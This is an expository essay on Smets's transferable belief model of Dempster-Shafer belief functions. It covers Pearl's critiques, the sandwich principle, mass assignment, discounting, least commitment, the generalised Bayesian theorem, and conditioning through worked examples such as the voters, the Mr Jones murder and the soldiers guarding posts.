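A defender of lower probabilities can easily reply that someone who holds a set of probability distributions revises it by conditioning each distribution, which isn't a matrix multiplication of masses, and has no reason to negate an opinion by moving masses around. The theorem shows that Smets's ways of changing beliefs work only on belief functions. He still has to argue, from examples such as the circuits, that every rational change of belief takes this form.

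### Two other readings of the same numbers

The first reading treats bel(A) as a lower bound on an unknown probability. This does not fit Dempster's conditioning, as the boiler gauge example showed. Smets also asks supporters of this reading to justify assuming that the bounds form a belief function, and Pearl's examples show that this is hard.

In one example, you know that each of two events has a probability of 0.5 but nothing about how they are related, as with two fair coins whose tosses may be linked. Any of the four joint outcomes could have a probability of 0, so each needs a belief of 0. But "the first coin lands heads" consists of two joint outcomes and needs a belief of 0.5, which has to come from a mass of 0.5 on that pair. The same holds for "first tails", "second heads" and "second tails". These four masses add up to 2, but the total mass must be 1.

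Shafer says he chose the name "belief function" to set his theory apart from probability bounds, and he was disappointed that people were still debating the distinction in 1992. You can always write down the family of probabilities that lie above a belief function, but he thinks that for evidence like Betty's this family is only a mathematical construct.

The other reading, Pearl's own, is harder to dismiss. It starts with a list of logical theories whose probabilities sum to one. The belief in A is the total probability of the theories from which A follows. In the witness example, one theory includes the axiom "what the witness says is true" and has probability 0.7, and the other lacks it and has probability 0.3. You can prove that the killer is a man only in the first theory, so the probability of a proof is 0.7. You can't prove in either theory that the killer is a woman, which explains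 how a statement and its denial can both have low belief. Bel(A) is then the ordinary probability that a proof of A exists.

Pearl also looked for situations in which people would want to know this number. Suppose you are planning a construction project and have estimates of the chance that each resource will run out. You may want to know the probability that you will be forced to change the design because no alternative remains, which is a probability of necessity. But some combinations of shortages would make the whole schedule impossible. Such a combination may really occur, so you shouldn't discard it and rescale the rest, as Dempster's rule does. Pearl concluded that the rule was unsuitable for such applications. Smets's version does not rescale, and would leave the probability of an impossible schedule on the empty set, where a planner could read it off.

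Around 1990, Smets agreed that the provability reading fits belief functions before any new information arrives, but he thought it lacked an account of conditioning. He thought someone might yet show it to be analogous to his own model, and he later published a paper on how to derive belief functions, and condition them, using the probability of provability. He still did not adopt this reading as the meaning of belief, understandably, since a probability over theories amounts to an interpretation space.

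Shafer worries that talk of proofs makes the link between a witness and a conclusion look permanent. He points out that as he goes through life listening to witnesses like Betty, he will not prove 90% of the time that a tree fell on his car. Pearl answers that the proof takes Betty's actual testimony as given, and that only her reliability varies. Pearl's position seems stronger, because the only random event he needs is whether the witness is reliable, which Shafer uses too. Pearl (1999) told a mailing list that the provability reading had ended his struggle to understand the theory.

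### Pearl's criticisms and Smets's reply

In his 1990 paper, Pearl considered both how to interpret belief functions and whether they can do what people want from them. Smets replied in 1992 with *Resolving Misunderstandings about Belief Functions*, and Pearl quoted and disputed the reply point by point in a rejoinder.

Pearl's first complaint is about rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly" or "this disease leads to that complication". People who built expert systems with belief functions usually encoded "if A then B" as a mass on the statement "not A, or B". Suppose a patient has either hepatitis or cirrhosis, and hepatitis leads to a certain complication with strength 0.9 and cirrhosis with strength 0.7. The belief that this patient will have the complication should intuitively be between 0.7 and 0.9. The encoding gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because you can prove the complication only if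 both rules hold. Adding detail makes the result worse, as splitting cirrhosis into four subtypes with strengths 0.999, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers the belief to below 0.06.

In another example, one rule says that intelligent people are popular and another that fat people are unpopular, each with strength m. If we learn that Joe is fat, the calculation gives a belief of m² that he is not intelligent, which is 0.64 when m = 0.8.

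Smets replied that such results come from constraints the analyst has in mind but leaves out, and that adding them will make the answer satisfactory. Pearl says the missing constraint is that weight and intelligence are independent, and asks how to write it in the language of the model. Pearl also reports a more general defence, in which Smets classed many of the difficulties as problems of "poorly known probabilities" and said that he had developed his model without any link to probability "just to avoid any such criticism". Pearl calls this position convenient but dangerous, since it excuses the model from representing most of what people know.

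Smets's reply is enough to defend the model's consistency, but it is a weak defence of the model's usefulness, because experts do know things like "this symptom accompanies this disease in most cases". If the model cannot use such knowledge, its users need another tool that can.

The second complaint is that belief functions can violate what Pearl calls the sandwich principle, and he gives three cases where they do. Under this principle, your current belief in Q should lie between the belief you would have after learning B and the belief you would have after learning not-B.

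Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey. Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin, and Paul wins $1000 if Peter is right. Paul thinks he has a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the sandwich. But his belief in winning is 0, because neither result of the coin guarantees a win. If he learns what is in the sandwich, his belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey.

Someone will select a killer from three candidates, and you do not know how. Each candidate independently picks a weapon at random, a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8. You can be sure of a gun only if all three pick one, so your belief in a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008. Once you learn who the killer is, your belief rises to 0.2, whoever it is. Smets devised this example and used it to argue against the sandwich principle. He defended the 0.008 by imagining that a lover of knives selects the killer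 after seeing which weapon each candidate has picked.

Art, Bob and Carl are in prison, and one of them will be executed, each with probability one third. A guard who knows which one will die agrees to tell Art the name of another prisoner who will be released. Whether the guard names Bob or Carl, Art's belief in his own execution rises to one half after rescaling.

A Bayesian analysis of the prisoners depends on how the guard chooses between the other two names when Art is the victim. If he always names Carl in that case, the answer "Carl" gives Art a probability of 1/2 of being the victim. If he never names Carl, the probability is 0, and if he tosses a coin, it is 1/3. Pearl writes that Smets accepted 1/2 as reasonable because it allows for a hostile Nature. But belief and plausibility are both 1/2 here, and no single policy of taking the worst or the best case produces both numbers from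 a range of 0 to 1/2.

Pearl also imagines a thousand guards, unaware of one another, who all name Carl. Art should surely then suspect that Bob is the victim, which would have left the guards no choice. The belief functions still give one half.

An agent in Smets's model bets with pignistic probabilities rather than its beliefs, so those probabilities are worth working out too. The frame in the table lists every combination of the relevant facts, such as each killer with each weapon.

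| Case | Belief before the news | Belief after the news, whichever it is | Betting probability before | Betting probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul wins | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The killer uses a gun | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Art is the victim | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

The examples of Paul and the gun stop being paradoxes once you look at the bets. Paul would pay the same for his chance before and after hearing about the sandwich. With the gun, though, the agent has to choose the right frame, because a frame that lists only the two weapons gives a betting (pignistic) probability of 0.008 + 0.48/2 = 0.248. The paradox remains in the prisoners' case. Art would accept different odds after hearing the answer, even though he could have predicted that any answer would change them. Pearl says in general terms that the pignistic probability does not protect an agent in this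 case, and the calculation supports him.

Pearl also asked how a user of the model could include the knowledge that someone selects the killer non-randomly before any weapon is picked, and so avoid the 0.008. The user could treat the weapon as a chance event from the start and put a mass of 0.2 directly on "gun", which fits Smets's view that known probabilities constrain beliefs. But the user then has to know the answer before building the model, rather than deriving it from the rules.

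Shafer and Smets both deny that the sandwich principle is a general rule of good reasoning. Shafer adds that sets of probabilities break it too, a point he takes from Nic Wilson, another participant in the discussion. Pearl replies that sets of probabilities still obey a weaker version, since the range before the news always lies within the outer limits of the ranges after it. The prisoners example violates even this version. Shafer argues that Art should not apply the rule at all, because the guard always gives an answer that keeps Art among the candidates. Bayesians make the same mistake if they condition on "Carl will be released" instead of on "the guard said so". This defence of the theory works only if users can recognise biased information when they get it.

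Pearl thinks that belief functions are a natural way to describe a single item of evidence. When someone says "I think B is true, but I'm only 20% sure", they mean to raise your confidence in B, and a mass of 0.2 on B captures this better than a probability of 0.2. At the end of his 1990 paper, he proposes translating each mass assignment into a likelihood for every single answer, which is the sum of the masses on the sets that contain it, and then applying Bayes' theorem to a prior distribution. With a prior, Dempster's rule gives the same result, so it is unclear why the masses should be kept. According to Pearl, Smets found the idea "not so enlightening" and did not say what would be lost by adopting it.

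Translating belief masses into likelihoods loses nothing for people who have a prior, but it does lose something for people who have none. Suppose that your evidence in the murder case puts a mass of 0.5 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.5 on {Mary}. Each suspect belongs to one of these sets, so all three get a likelihood of 0.5. A Bayesian treats equal likelihoods as no evidence, so if the suspects started at one third each, they stay there. In Smets's model, an agent who started with one third on each would agree with the Bayesian, but an agent with no prior opinion would bet on Mary with a probability of one half. The third premise is about whether anyone can lack a prior.

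## Choosing the possible answers and assigning the masses

Much of the argument between Pearl and Smets was about how to set up a problem, such as which facts to put in the frame and how to write down a rule that has exceptions. The mathematics helps little with this. Denœux (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, a tutorial, remarks that the basic theory explains how to compute with belief functions but "does not tell us where belief functions come from". In simple cases you can follow these steps:

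1. List the possible answers to the question.
2. Decide how finely to divide them.
3. State each piece of evidence separately.
4. For each piece, ask which set of answers it supports and how strongly, and put that much mass on the set.
5. Leave the rest of the unit on the whole frame.

Take a murder with three suspects, Ann, Ben and Carl, so that Ω = {Ann, Ben, Carl}. Ann and Carl are blond. A witness whose reliability you put at 0.7 says that the killer is a man. The police found a blond hair at the scene, but it may have been there before the murder, so you give only 0.6 to the idea that the killer left it. An informer names Ann, and you trust him to degree 0.5. (The case adapts one that Denœux uses.)

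| Evidence | Mass on the set it supports | Mass on Ω | pl({Ann}) | pl({Ben}) | pl({Carl}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness: "a man" | m₁({Ben, Carl}) = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Blond hair | m₂({Ann, Carl}) = 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Informer: "Ann" | m₃({Ann}) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three assignments stay separate until you combine them, which is a later step with conditions of its own.

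People most often go wrong at step 5, by putting the witness's remaining 0.3 on Ann because she is the only suspect he seems to exclude. But, as in the first murder case, a witness who didn't see properly tells you nothing about the killer. The 0.3 would belong on Ann only if you knew it was the chance that he was lying, since a lie about the killer's sex would mean that the killer was a woman. The masses therefore depend on what you would know if the source failed, as well as on how often it fails.

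### How finely to divide the answers

Pichon's doctoral thesis on the model, *Fonctions de Croyance* (2009), repeats Shafer's remark that the level of detail in a frame is always partly a matter of convention, since you can always split an answer further. For example, you could split "Ann" into "Ann alone" and "Ann with a helper". This is a refinement, like the step from factories to colours in the circuit example, and each mass moves to the new answers that replace the old ones. The informer's 0.5 moves from {Ann} to {Ann alone, Ann with a helper}, and the other 0.5 stays on the whole frame, which now has four members.

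As with the circuits, the split changes no belief, and you still believe to degree 0.5 that Ann did it. Your belief in "Ann alone" is 0, because the informer didn't mention a helper one way or the other. You could have moved the whole 0.5 to "Ann alone" and kept the same belief in Ann, but then you would claim to know something about the helper. (The betting probabilities can change, because they depend on the betting frame.)

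Merging answers is riskier. Suppose you care only about the killer's sex and use the frame {woman, man}. The witness's 0.7 goes on "man", and you lose nothing. But the hair supports a set of one woman and one man, so its 0.6 joins the other 0.4 on the whole frame, and you lose the evidence from the hair. If you later learned that Carl had an alibi, the hair would point to Ann, and so to a woman, but you could no longer use it.

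You should divide the answers finely enough that every piece of evidence, including evidence you expect later, corresponds to a set of them. A finer division takes more computation, since ten answers have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million.

The list should also include the true answer. If a stranger might have killed the victim, you can add "someone else", but then no set of answers matches the witness's statement, since a stranger may be a man or a woman. Adding "another man" and "another woman" instead solves this. Smets also allows an open world, in which the true answer may be missing from the list.

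### Sources you only partly trust

The witness's assignment is an example of *discounting*. Suppose a source offers you a basic belief assignment m, and you believe to degree 1 − α that the source is reliable. If it is reliable, you adopt m as your own opinion. If it isn't, you have learned nothing and your belief stays vacuous. The discounted assignment m′ mixes the two cases:

m′(A) = (1 − α) m(A), for every set A other than Ω,

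m′(Ω) = (1 − α) m(Ω) + α.

The witness says without qualification that the killer is a man, so we put a mass of 1 on {Ben, Carl}. Discounting this with α = 0.3 gives m₁. You can also discount an assignment that already includes some doubt. If you heard the informer's story only through a police officer whom you trust to degree 0.8, the mass on Ann would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and the mass on the frame would rise to 0.6. Denœux derives the discounting formula from the model's other operations, so it requires no new assumption about how belief moves.

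A single α may be too crude, because a source can be good at recognising some things and bad at others. Denœux gives the example of a sensor that has to tell airplanes, helicopters and rockets apart. It is reliable with probability 0.4 when the target is an airplane and 0.9 when the target is a helicopter or a rocket. It divides its mass evenly, 0.5 on "airplane" and 0.5 on "rocket". *Contextual discounting* widens each mass according to the ways in which the report could be wrong:

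- The mass on "airplane" would be misplaced only if the target were a helicopter or a rocket, and with those the sensor fails only one time in ten. So 0.45 stays on "airplane", and 0.05 goes to the whole frame.
- The mass on "rocket" could easily be misplaced, since the sensor often fails with airplanes. Only 0.18 stays on "rocket", while 0.27 goes to "airplane or rocket", 0.02 to "helicopter or rocket" and 0.03 to the whole frame.

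The sensor is worse at recognising airplanes, but its report of an airplane correctly keeps more of its mass. The amount kept depends on how the sensor behaves when the target is something else.

Discounting only shifts the difficulty to choosing α, which you can sometimes estimate. In 2004, Smets, Zied Elouedi and Khaled Mellouli published a method for evaluating the reliability of a sensor in a classification task. The method requires past cases in which you know the right answer, and for an informer you may have none.

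### When the evidence does not fix every mass

Often you know some of the beliefs but not the whole mass assignment. Smets imagines that another agent tells you two of his beliefs about the frame {a, b, c}, bel({a}) = 0.3 and bel({b, c}) = 0.5, and that you are willing to adopt his opinion. Since {a} has no smaller non-empty subset, m({a}) must be 0.3. The 0.5 may be on {b, c}, {b} or {c}, or divided among them. The remaining 0.2 may be on {a, b}, {a, c} or the whole frame.

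Under the principle of least commitment, you give no set more support than you can justify, so you leave the 0.5 on {b, c} and put the 0.2 on the whole frame. If you put the 0.2 on {a, b} instead, your belief in "a or b" would be 0.5 rather than 0.3, and you have no evidence for the increase. In general, an assignment m₂ is no more committed than m₁ if their plausibilities satisfy pl₁(A) ≤ pl₂(A) for every set A. Vacuous belief is the least committed. Smets compares the principle to the Bayesian practice of choosing the distribution with the most entropy, which is roughly the most even one that fits the facts.

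The same principle lets you use an opinion that someone formed on a narrower question. Suppose a detective who assumed Ann was innocent gives 0.6 to Carl and 0.4 to "Ben or Carl", but you don't want to make that assumption. The least committed assignment consistent with his opinion adds Ann to each of his sets, so it gives 0.6 to {Ann, Carl} and 0.4 to Ω. If you then learn that Ann is innocent, you get his opinion back.

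Sometimes no single least committed assignment exists. Suppose you know only that no suspect has a plausibility above one half. You could put 0.5 on {Ann, Ben} and 0.5 on {Carl}, or 0.5 on {Ann, Carl} and 0.5 on {Ben}. The first gives "Ann or Carl" a plausibility of 1 and "Ann or Ben" only 0.5, and the second does the reverse. An assignment less committed than both would need a plausibility of 1 for every pair, which leaves no mass on single suspects. But then every mass counts towards the plausibility of at least two suspects, so the three plausibilities add up to at least 2, when they can add up to at most 1.5.

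Smets says that in such cases you need an extra requirement, such as a measure of how much information an assignment contains. His own measure adds up −ln q(A) over all sets A, where q(A) is the total mass on the sets that contain A. Pichon applies it to two assignments on {a, b, c} that plausibility cannot rank:

| | m({b}) | m({b, c}) | m(Ω) | pl({a}) | pl({c}) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
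| First | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.22 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.76 |

By this measure you would choose the second. But Pichon also notes that several such measures exist, with no agreement on which to use, and that the several definitions of "less committed" do not always agree. The principle is therefore a good guide when it picks out one assignment. Otherwise the user has to make a choice that the evidence doesn't settle.

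### From observations to hypotheses

Doctors and engineers usually know how likely an observation is under each hypothesis, and want to reason from the observation back to the hypotheses. Bayes' theorem does this with probabilities, but it needs a prior probability for each hypothesis. Smets's *generalised Bayesian theorem* needs no prior, because it can start from vacuous belief about the hypotheses.

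Suppose an observation x has a plausibility of 0.8 under hypothesis 1, 0.4 under hypothesis 2 and 0.1 under hypothesis 3. The calculation has three steps.

A plausibility of 0.8 for x under hypothesis 1 means that, under that hypothesis, you would have had a belief of 0.2 that x would not happen. The principle of least commitment turns this into a mass of 0.2 on the statement "hypothesis 1 is false, or x does not happen", and leaves the other 0.8 uncommitted. You do the same for the other two hypotheses.

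After you observe x, the 0.2 supports "hypothesis 1 is false", which is the set {2, 3}. In the same way, hypothesis 2 gives a mass of 0.6 to {1, 3}, and hypothesis 3 gives a mass of 0.9 to {1, 2}.

Finally, you combine the three assignments with the conjunctive rule, multiplying masses and intersecting sets. The resulting mass on a set A is the product of the plausibility of x under each hypothesis in A and one minus the plausibility of x under each hypothesis outside A.

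| Set of hypotheses | Calculation | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.432 |
| {2} | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.072 |
| {3} | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.012 |
| {1, 2} | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.288 |
| {1, 3} | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.048 |
| {2, 3} | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.008 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.032 |
| empty set | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.108 |

The four sets that contain hypothesis 1 have a total mass of 0.8, so hypothesis 1 has a plausibility of 0.8 after the observation, the same as the plausibility of the observation under hypothesis 1. Your belief in hypothesis 1 is only 0.432, because much of that 0.8 lies on sets that also contain hypothesis 2. The mass of 0.108 on the empty set counts against all three hypotheses.

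If you have a prior, you combine it with this result. With a prior of one third on each hypothesis, the three get 0.615, 0.308 and 0.077 after normalisation. Bayes' theorem gives the same numbers if 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 are probabilities, and Smets named his theorem after Bayes' because of this agreement.

Smets derived the theorem from a set of requirements. The central one is that if two observations x and y are independent under each hypothesis, you should get the same answer whether you process them together or process them one at a time and combine the results. Independence here means that, under each hypothesis, the plausibility of both observations is the product of their separate plausibilities. *Independence, Conditionality and Structure of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2017) objects that Smets's "cognitive independence" covers ordinary statistical independence only for uniform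 distributions. That objection concerns a condition he stated as a set of equalities between conditional beliefs. It does not apply to the product condition, which for probabilities is the usual definition of independence.

Observations that favour no hypothesis cause a more serious difficulty. If you toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with your question, heads has a plausibility of 0.5 under all three hypotheses, and a Bayesian learns nothing from it. But the theorem puts 0.125 on each of the eight subsets, so your belief in each hypothesis rises from 0 to 0.125. After ten tosses, the exact sequence has a plausibility of 1/1024 under each hypothesis. Nearly all the mass is now on the empty set, and if you normalise, each hypothesis gets a belief of about one third, so the irrelevant tosses have turned total ignorance into roughly equal probabilities.

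You can leave out observations you know to be irrelevant, but this doesn't help with those that are nearly irrelevant. You can also rescale the plausibilities so that the largest is 1, and a coin toss then leaves your belief vacuous. A formula by Alain Appriou for sensors, which Denœux presents, includes a scaling factor you could use for this. But rescaling breaks Smets's central requirement, that processing observations together or one at a time gives the same belief. Suppose x has plausibilities of 0.8 and 0.4 under two hypotheses, and y has 0.4 and 0.8. Together they have 0.32 under each, which rescales to 1 and 1 and gives vacuous belief. One at a time, they rescale to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and combining the resulting beliefs puts a mass of 0.25 on each hypothesis. So you have to give up either this requirement or the principle that irrelevant evidence changes nothing.

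The theorem also encodes conditional statements in the way Pearl criticized, so it is hard to accept the theorem but reject the low belief he objected to in the case of hepatitis or cirrhosis.

### Training data with partly known classes

Smets considers practical examples a better test than small puzzles, and one of them uses most of the steps above. A clinician has records of 300 patients from the 1980s, each classed as having form A or form B of a disease. Doctors then discover a form C. A patient recorded as A may therefore have A or C, and one recorded as B may have B or C, but nobody can re-examine them. The clinician also has 200 newer records with the correct class, and wants a program that classifies new patients using all 500 records.

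In 1995 Denœux introduced a method for classifying a new patient from the records of old patients, even when the old patients' classes are not known exactly. Each record supports the set of classes the old patient might belong to, such as {A, C}. The program discounts that support according to how much the two patients' measurements differ, so a close match puts a large mass on {A, C} and a distant one leaves nearly all the mass on the whole frame. It then combines the masses from all the records with Dempster's rule and chooses the class with the highest pignistic probability.

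Smets reports tests in which Yves De Smet compared the program with discriminant analysis, a standard statistical classifier. In a test with three classes, the program was trained on records that each named two possible classes, while discriminant analysis was given the true class of every record. Over five runs, the program classified an average of 92% of new cases correctly, against 93% for discriminant analysis. In a test with five classes, each wrong class had a 50% chance of being included in a record's label, and the program averaged 83%, against 87% for discriminant analysis. The data suited discriminant analysis perfectly, so the program lost little accuracy by having vague labels.

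Some tests used exact labels. When the groups differed in the shape of their spread, which violates an assumption of discriminant analysis, the program classified 73% of cases correctly and discriminant analysis 51%. The results on real data with exact labels were mixed. Smets says the program did as well as three established methods, but on a set of diabetes records it classified 93.5% correctly and the others between 97.3% and 99.1%.

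The tests show that set-valued labels work, but not that belief functions are the best way to use them, because no test included a probabilistic method that also had to learn from vague labels. Smets acknowledges this gap and explains that any such method needs extra assumptions, and that its performance would depend on how good they are. The artificial labels also always included the true class, which a real hospital can't count on.

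### What makes 0.7 the right number

None of these methods gives a reason to assign the witness 0.7 rather than 0.6. A worked example on the site of the R Project, which distributes free statistical software, gives a drunk witness 0.8, with the comment that the number seems to come from nowhere and is a subjective judgement. A critic can also object that if a mass is neither a probability nor a frequency, two people who both say "0.7" may not mean the same thing, and nothing outside the model can correct either of them.

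One reply is to base the masses on a track record. If witnesses in similar conditions have been right 70% of the time, the number has a clear meaning. Smets can accept this, but it doesn't cover evidence without a track record. Shafer's coded messages do cover such evidence, but Smets objected to their appeal to chance.

Smets replies that bets fix what the numbers mean, just as they do for a Bayesian's probabilities. He agrees that belief is not directly observable and says it is useless to study beliefs without studying decisions. Denœux describes how to get masses from an expert's bets. For each answer, the expert gives the fair price of a ticket that pays one euro if that answer is true. Suppose the prices for three answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Many assignments lead to these prices. One puts masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the single answers. Another puts 0.5 on the first answer, 0.2 on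 the first two together and 0.3 on the whole frame. Denœux chooses the second because it is the least committed, by an ordering based on q.

You can't tell from the prices alone whether the expert has a precise probability in mind or is largely ignorant, and under least commitment you assume as much ignorance as the prices allow. If you regroup or split the answers and ask again, an ignorant expert who follows the model will change the prices, while an expert with a precise probability will not. Smets cites Nic Wilson's result that bel is the lower limit of the pignistic probabilities from every possible betting frame. In principle, then, a complete set of prices determines the masses.

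This answers the objection that masses have no observable meaning only for someone who accepts the pignistic rule, because that rule connects the masses to the prices. A Bayesian would say that an expert whose prices change when you merely regroup the answers has made a mistake rather than revealed a belief.

You can check beliefs about repeatable events without using bets. Denœux describes *predictive belief functions*, for questions such as how long the next bearing from a factory will last, given the lifetimes of 20 others. He requires that the beliefs approach the true chances as the sample grows, and that in at least, say, 95% of samples, no belief exceeds the true chance of the event. Others could then observe that someone was wrong if their beliefs regularly exceeded the chances. But this check works only if there is a true chance, and there is none for whether Ann is the killer, so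 you can check the informer's 0.5 only by looking at the bets you would accept.

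## Revising belief when an answer is ruled out

A basic belief assignment describes your opinion at one moment. When new evidence supports some answers to a degree, you combine it with that assignment. But if you learn for certain that an answer is impossible, for example because a suspect has an alibi, you use a simpler rule, which gives the model its name.

In the first murder case, a mass of 0.7 lies on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on the whole frame. If you learn that Phil is innocent, the 0.7 that supported "Phil or Tom" moves to {Tom}, and the 0.3 moves to {Tom, Mary}. Your belief that Tom did it rises from 0 to 0.7. Smets called the model "transferable" because mass moves in this way.

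In general, suppose you learn that every answer outside a set B is impossible. *Dempster's conditioning* moves each mass m(X) to the part of X that lies inside B. If B̄ is the set of answers outside B, the new values are

m(A | B) = Σ m(X), summed over all sets X whose part inside B is exactly A,

bel(A | B) = bel(A ∪ B̄) − bel(B̄),

pl(A | B) = pl(A ∩ B).

In the murder case, B is {Tom, Mary} and B̄ is {Phil}, so the belief in Tom is bel({Phil, Tom}) − bel({Phil}) = 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. Tom's plausibility stays at 1, because all the mass that could have gone to him still can.

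A mass that lies wholly outside B moves to the empty set. If both men turn out to be innocent, the 0.7 goes there and the 0.3 goes to Mary. If you are sure that the frame contains the true answer, you then divide the remaining masses by pl(B), here 0.3, which gives Mary a belief of 1. You can't do this division when pl(B) = 0, but you can always move the masses. In *About Updating*, a 1991 conference paper, Smets (2013) distinguishes the news that the answer is not in B̄, which only removes names from the list, from the news that it is in B, which also means that the list was complete.

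If all your mass lies on single answers, none of it can move from one answer to another, and dividing by the remaining mass gives the ordinary conditional probability. Smets and the Bayesians therefore disagree only about how to revise mass on groups of answers. If Phil is cleared, Tom gets the whole 0.7 that was on the two of them together. Klawonn and Smets (2013), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, derive this transfer from the principle of least commitment.

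### Voters who change their minds

In an example from the 1991 paper, each mass is a group of people, so you can check the rule by counting. One hundred voters will choose among candidates a, b, c, d and e on Sunday. On Monday, each voter names the candidates they are still considering, and will later vote for one of them. Five voters answer {a}, 8 answer {a, b}, 15 answer {a, b, c}, 21 answer {b, c, d}, 29 answer {a, b, c, d} and 22 answer {d, e}. That night, a and b die in a car accident.

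The 15 voters who were considering a, b and c will now vote for c. Another 50 will choose between c and d, and 22 between d and e. The other 13 have no candidate left, and the forecast depends on what you know about them.

| What happens | Rule that fits | Share for c | Share for d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 cast blank votes | Dempster's conditioning | 15–65% | 0–72% |
| The 13 stay at home, and you count only the votes cast | Dempster's conditioning with normalisation | 17.2–74.7% | 0–82.8% |
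| The 13 must vote for someone, you don't know whom | a rule by Yager and Kohlas | 15–78% | 0–85% |
| The 13 vote for c, whose politics are closest to those of a and b | imaging, a rule by David Lewis | 28–78% | 0–72% |
| Everyone who was considering a or b drops out | the geometric rule | 0% | 0–100% |

On Monday, before anyone has died, you could instead ask what share of the people who will vote for c, d or e will choose c. The share may be as low as 0, since the 15 may all vote for a or b. It is at most 65 out of 87, or 74.7%, because 22 voters will certainly choose d or e. (Smets prints an upper limit of 100%, which must be a slip.) You get this range by taking every distribution of votes that fits Monday's answers and conditioning it on a vote for c, d or e. Someone who assumes that an unknown probability exists revises a family of probabilities in the same way.

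Both calculations are correct. After the accident, the 15 voters move to c because they vote after hearing the news. In Monday's question nobody moves, and you only leave some voters out of the count. Dempster's conditioning is therefore easy to accept when whoever makes the choice can still react to the news. People disagree about using it when the news only reveals something about a choice already made.

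### The murder of Mr Jones

Smets's best-known example, published in 1988, is about a choice already made. Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, use it as one of four test cases to compare their model with its rivals. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, a 1999 conference paper, retells it as follows. One of three assassins, Peter, Paul or Mary, has murdered Mr Jones on the orders of Big Boss. Big Boss tossed a fair coin to decide between a man and a woman, with heads for a man. You have no information about how he would have chosen between Peter and Paul. You then learn that the police were questioning Peter about another crime at the time of the murder.

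The coin gives a mass of 0.5 to {Mary} and 0.5 to {Peter, Paul}. Peter's alibi rules him out, so the mass on {Peter, Paul} moves to Paul, and Paul and Mary each have 0.5. In the transferable belief model, the alibi doesn't change your belief about how the coin landed.

A Bayesian who splits the men's half evenly starts with 0.25 for Peter, 0.25 for Paul and 0.5 for Mary. Ruling out Peter leaves 0.25 and 0.5, which rescale to 1/3 for Paul and 2/3 for Mary. More generally, let t be the probability that Big Boss would have picked Peter after heads. After the alibi, Mary's probability is

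0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − t)) = 1/(2 − t).

If you know nothing about t, you can condition every probability distribution that fits the coin toss. Mary's probability then lies between 0.5, for t = 0, and 1, for t = 1. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin, who criticized using Dempster's rule for this purpose, defended this answer.

Mary's probability is 2/3 if Big Boss would have tossed a second fair coin to choose between the men, and if the alibi came to light for reasons unrelated to who the killer was. If you don't know how he would have chosen, you can conclude from the same alibi only that her probability is between 0.5 and 1.

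A probability of 0.5 would be right in several other situations. Big Boss may never have intended to use Peter, so that t = 0. Peter may have been unavailable before the choice, so that heads would have meant Paul, just as the voters had to settle for c. Or the police may have set out to clear one innocent man. If Big Boss was equally likely to choose either man, and the police were equally likely to clear either when both were innocent, they would certainly clear Peter if Paul was the killer, but only half the time if Mary was. This halves Mary's odds against Paul, making the two equally likely.

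Voorbraak's story contains none of these situations. He agrees with Smets that the Bayesian's even split is an assumption without evidence, but rejecting that split does not lead to 0.5. If Big Boss had any inclination to use Peter, the alibi counts against heads, and no value of t makes it count against tails. You know the direction of any change but not its size. Smets can answer that t does not exist, since nothing you know supports a belief about which man Big Boss prefers. That answer follows from his premises, but it means ignoring evidence that can only favor tails. Critics have also used the case to construct bets that a user of the model loses.

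### The soldiers and the posts

In his conference paper from around 1990, Smets uses an example that separates three ways of learning something. An officer will pick one of three soldiers at random to guard one of an army camp's three posts. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or post 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. Before the officer picks, each soldier writes down where he will go if selected. You want to attack the camp, and you know all this, but not whom the officer picked or what the soldiers wrote.

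Each soldier contributes a mass of 1/3. Soldier 3's mass goes to {post 1}, soldier 1's to {post 1, post 2} and soldier 2's to the whole frame. Your belief that the guard is at post 1 is 1/3, and your belief that he is at post 1 or post 2 is 2/3.

Suppose you learn that post 2 is inaccessible and that the soldiers know it too. The officer's draw doesn't depend on the state of the posts, so each soldier still has a 1/3 chance of being chosen. Soldier 1, if chosen, will go to post 1, so your belief in post 1 rises to 2/3. A probabilist would also give post 1 a probability of at least 2/3.

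If you learn instead that the officer did not pick soldier 3, the news is about the draw itself, so you rescale the probabilities of the other two soldiers to 1/2 each, as in ordinary probability. Your belief in post 1 falls to 0, and your belief in "post 1 or post 2" is 1/2.

The dispute is about what to believe if you look at post 2 and find it empty. Dempster's conditioning gives the same beliefs as when post 2 was inaccessible, with 2/3 for post 1. But the soldiers wrote their notes without knowing that you would look, so all six sets of notes are still possible.

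| Set of notes | Soldier 1 | Soldier 2 | Soldier 3 | Who may be on duty if post 2 is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | post 1 | post 1 | post 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | post 1 | post 2 | post 1 | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | post 1 | post 3 | post 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | post 2 | post 1 | post 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | post 2 | post 2 | post 1 | 3 |
| 6 | post 2 | post 3 | post 1 | 2 or 3 |

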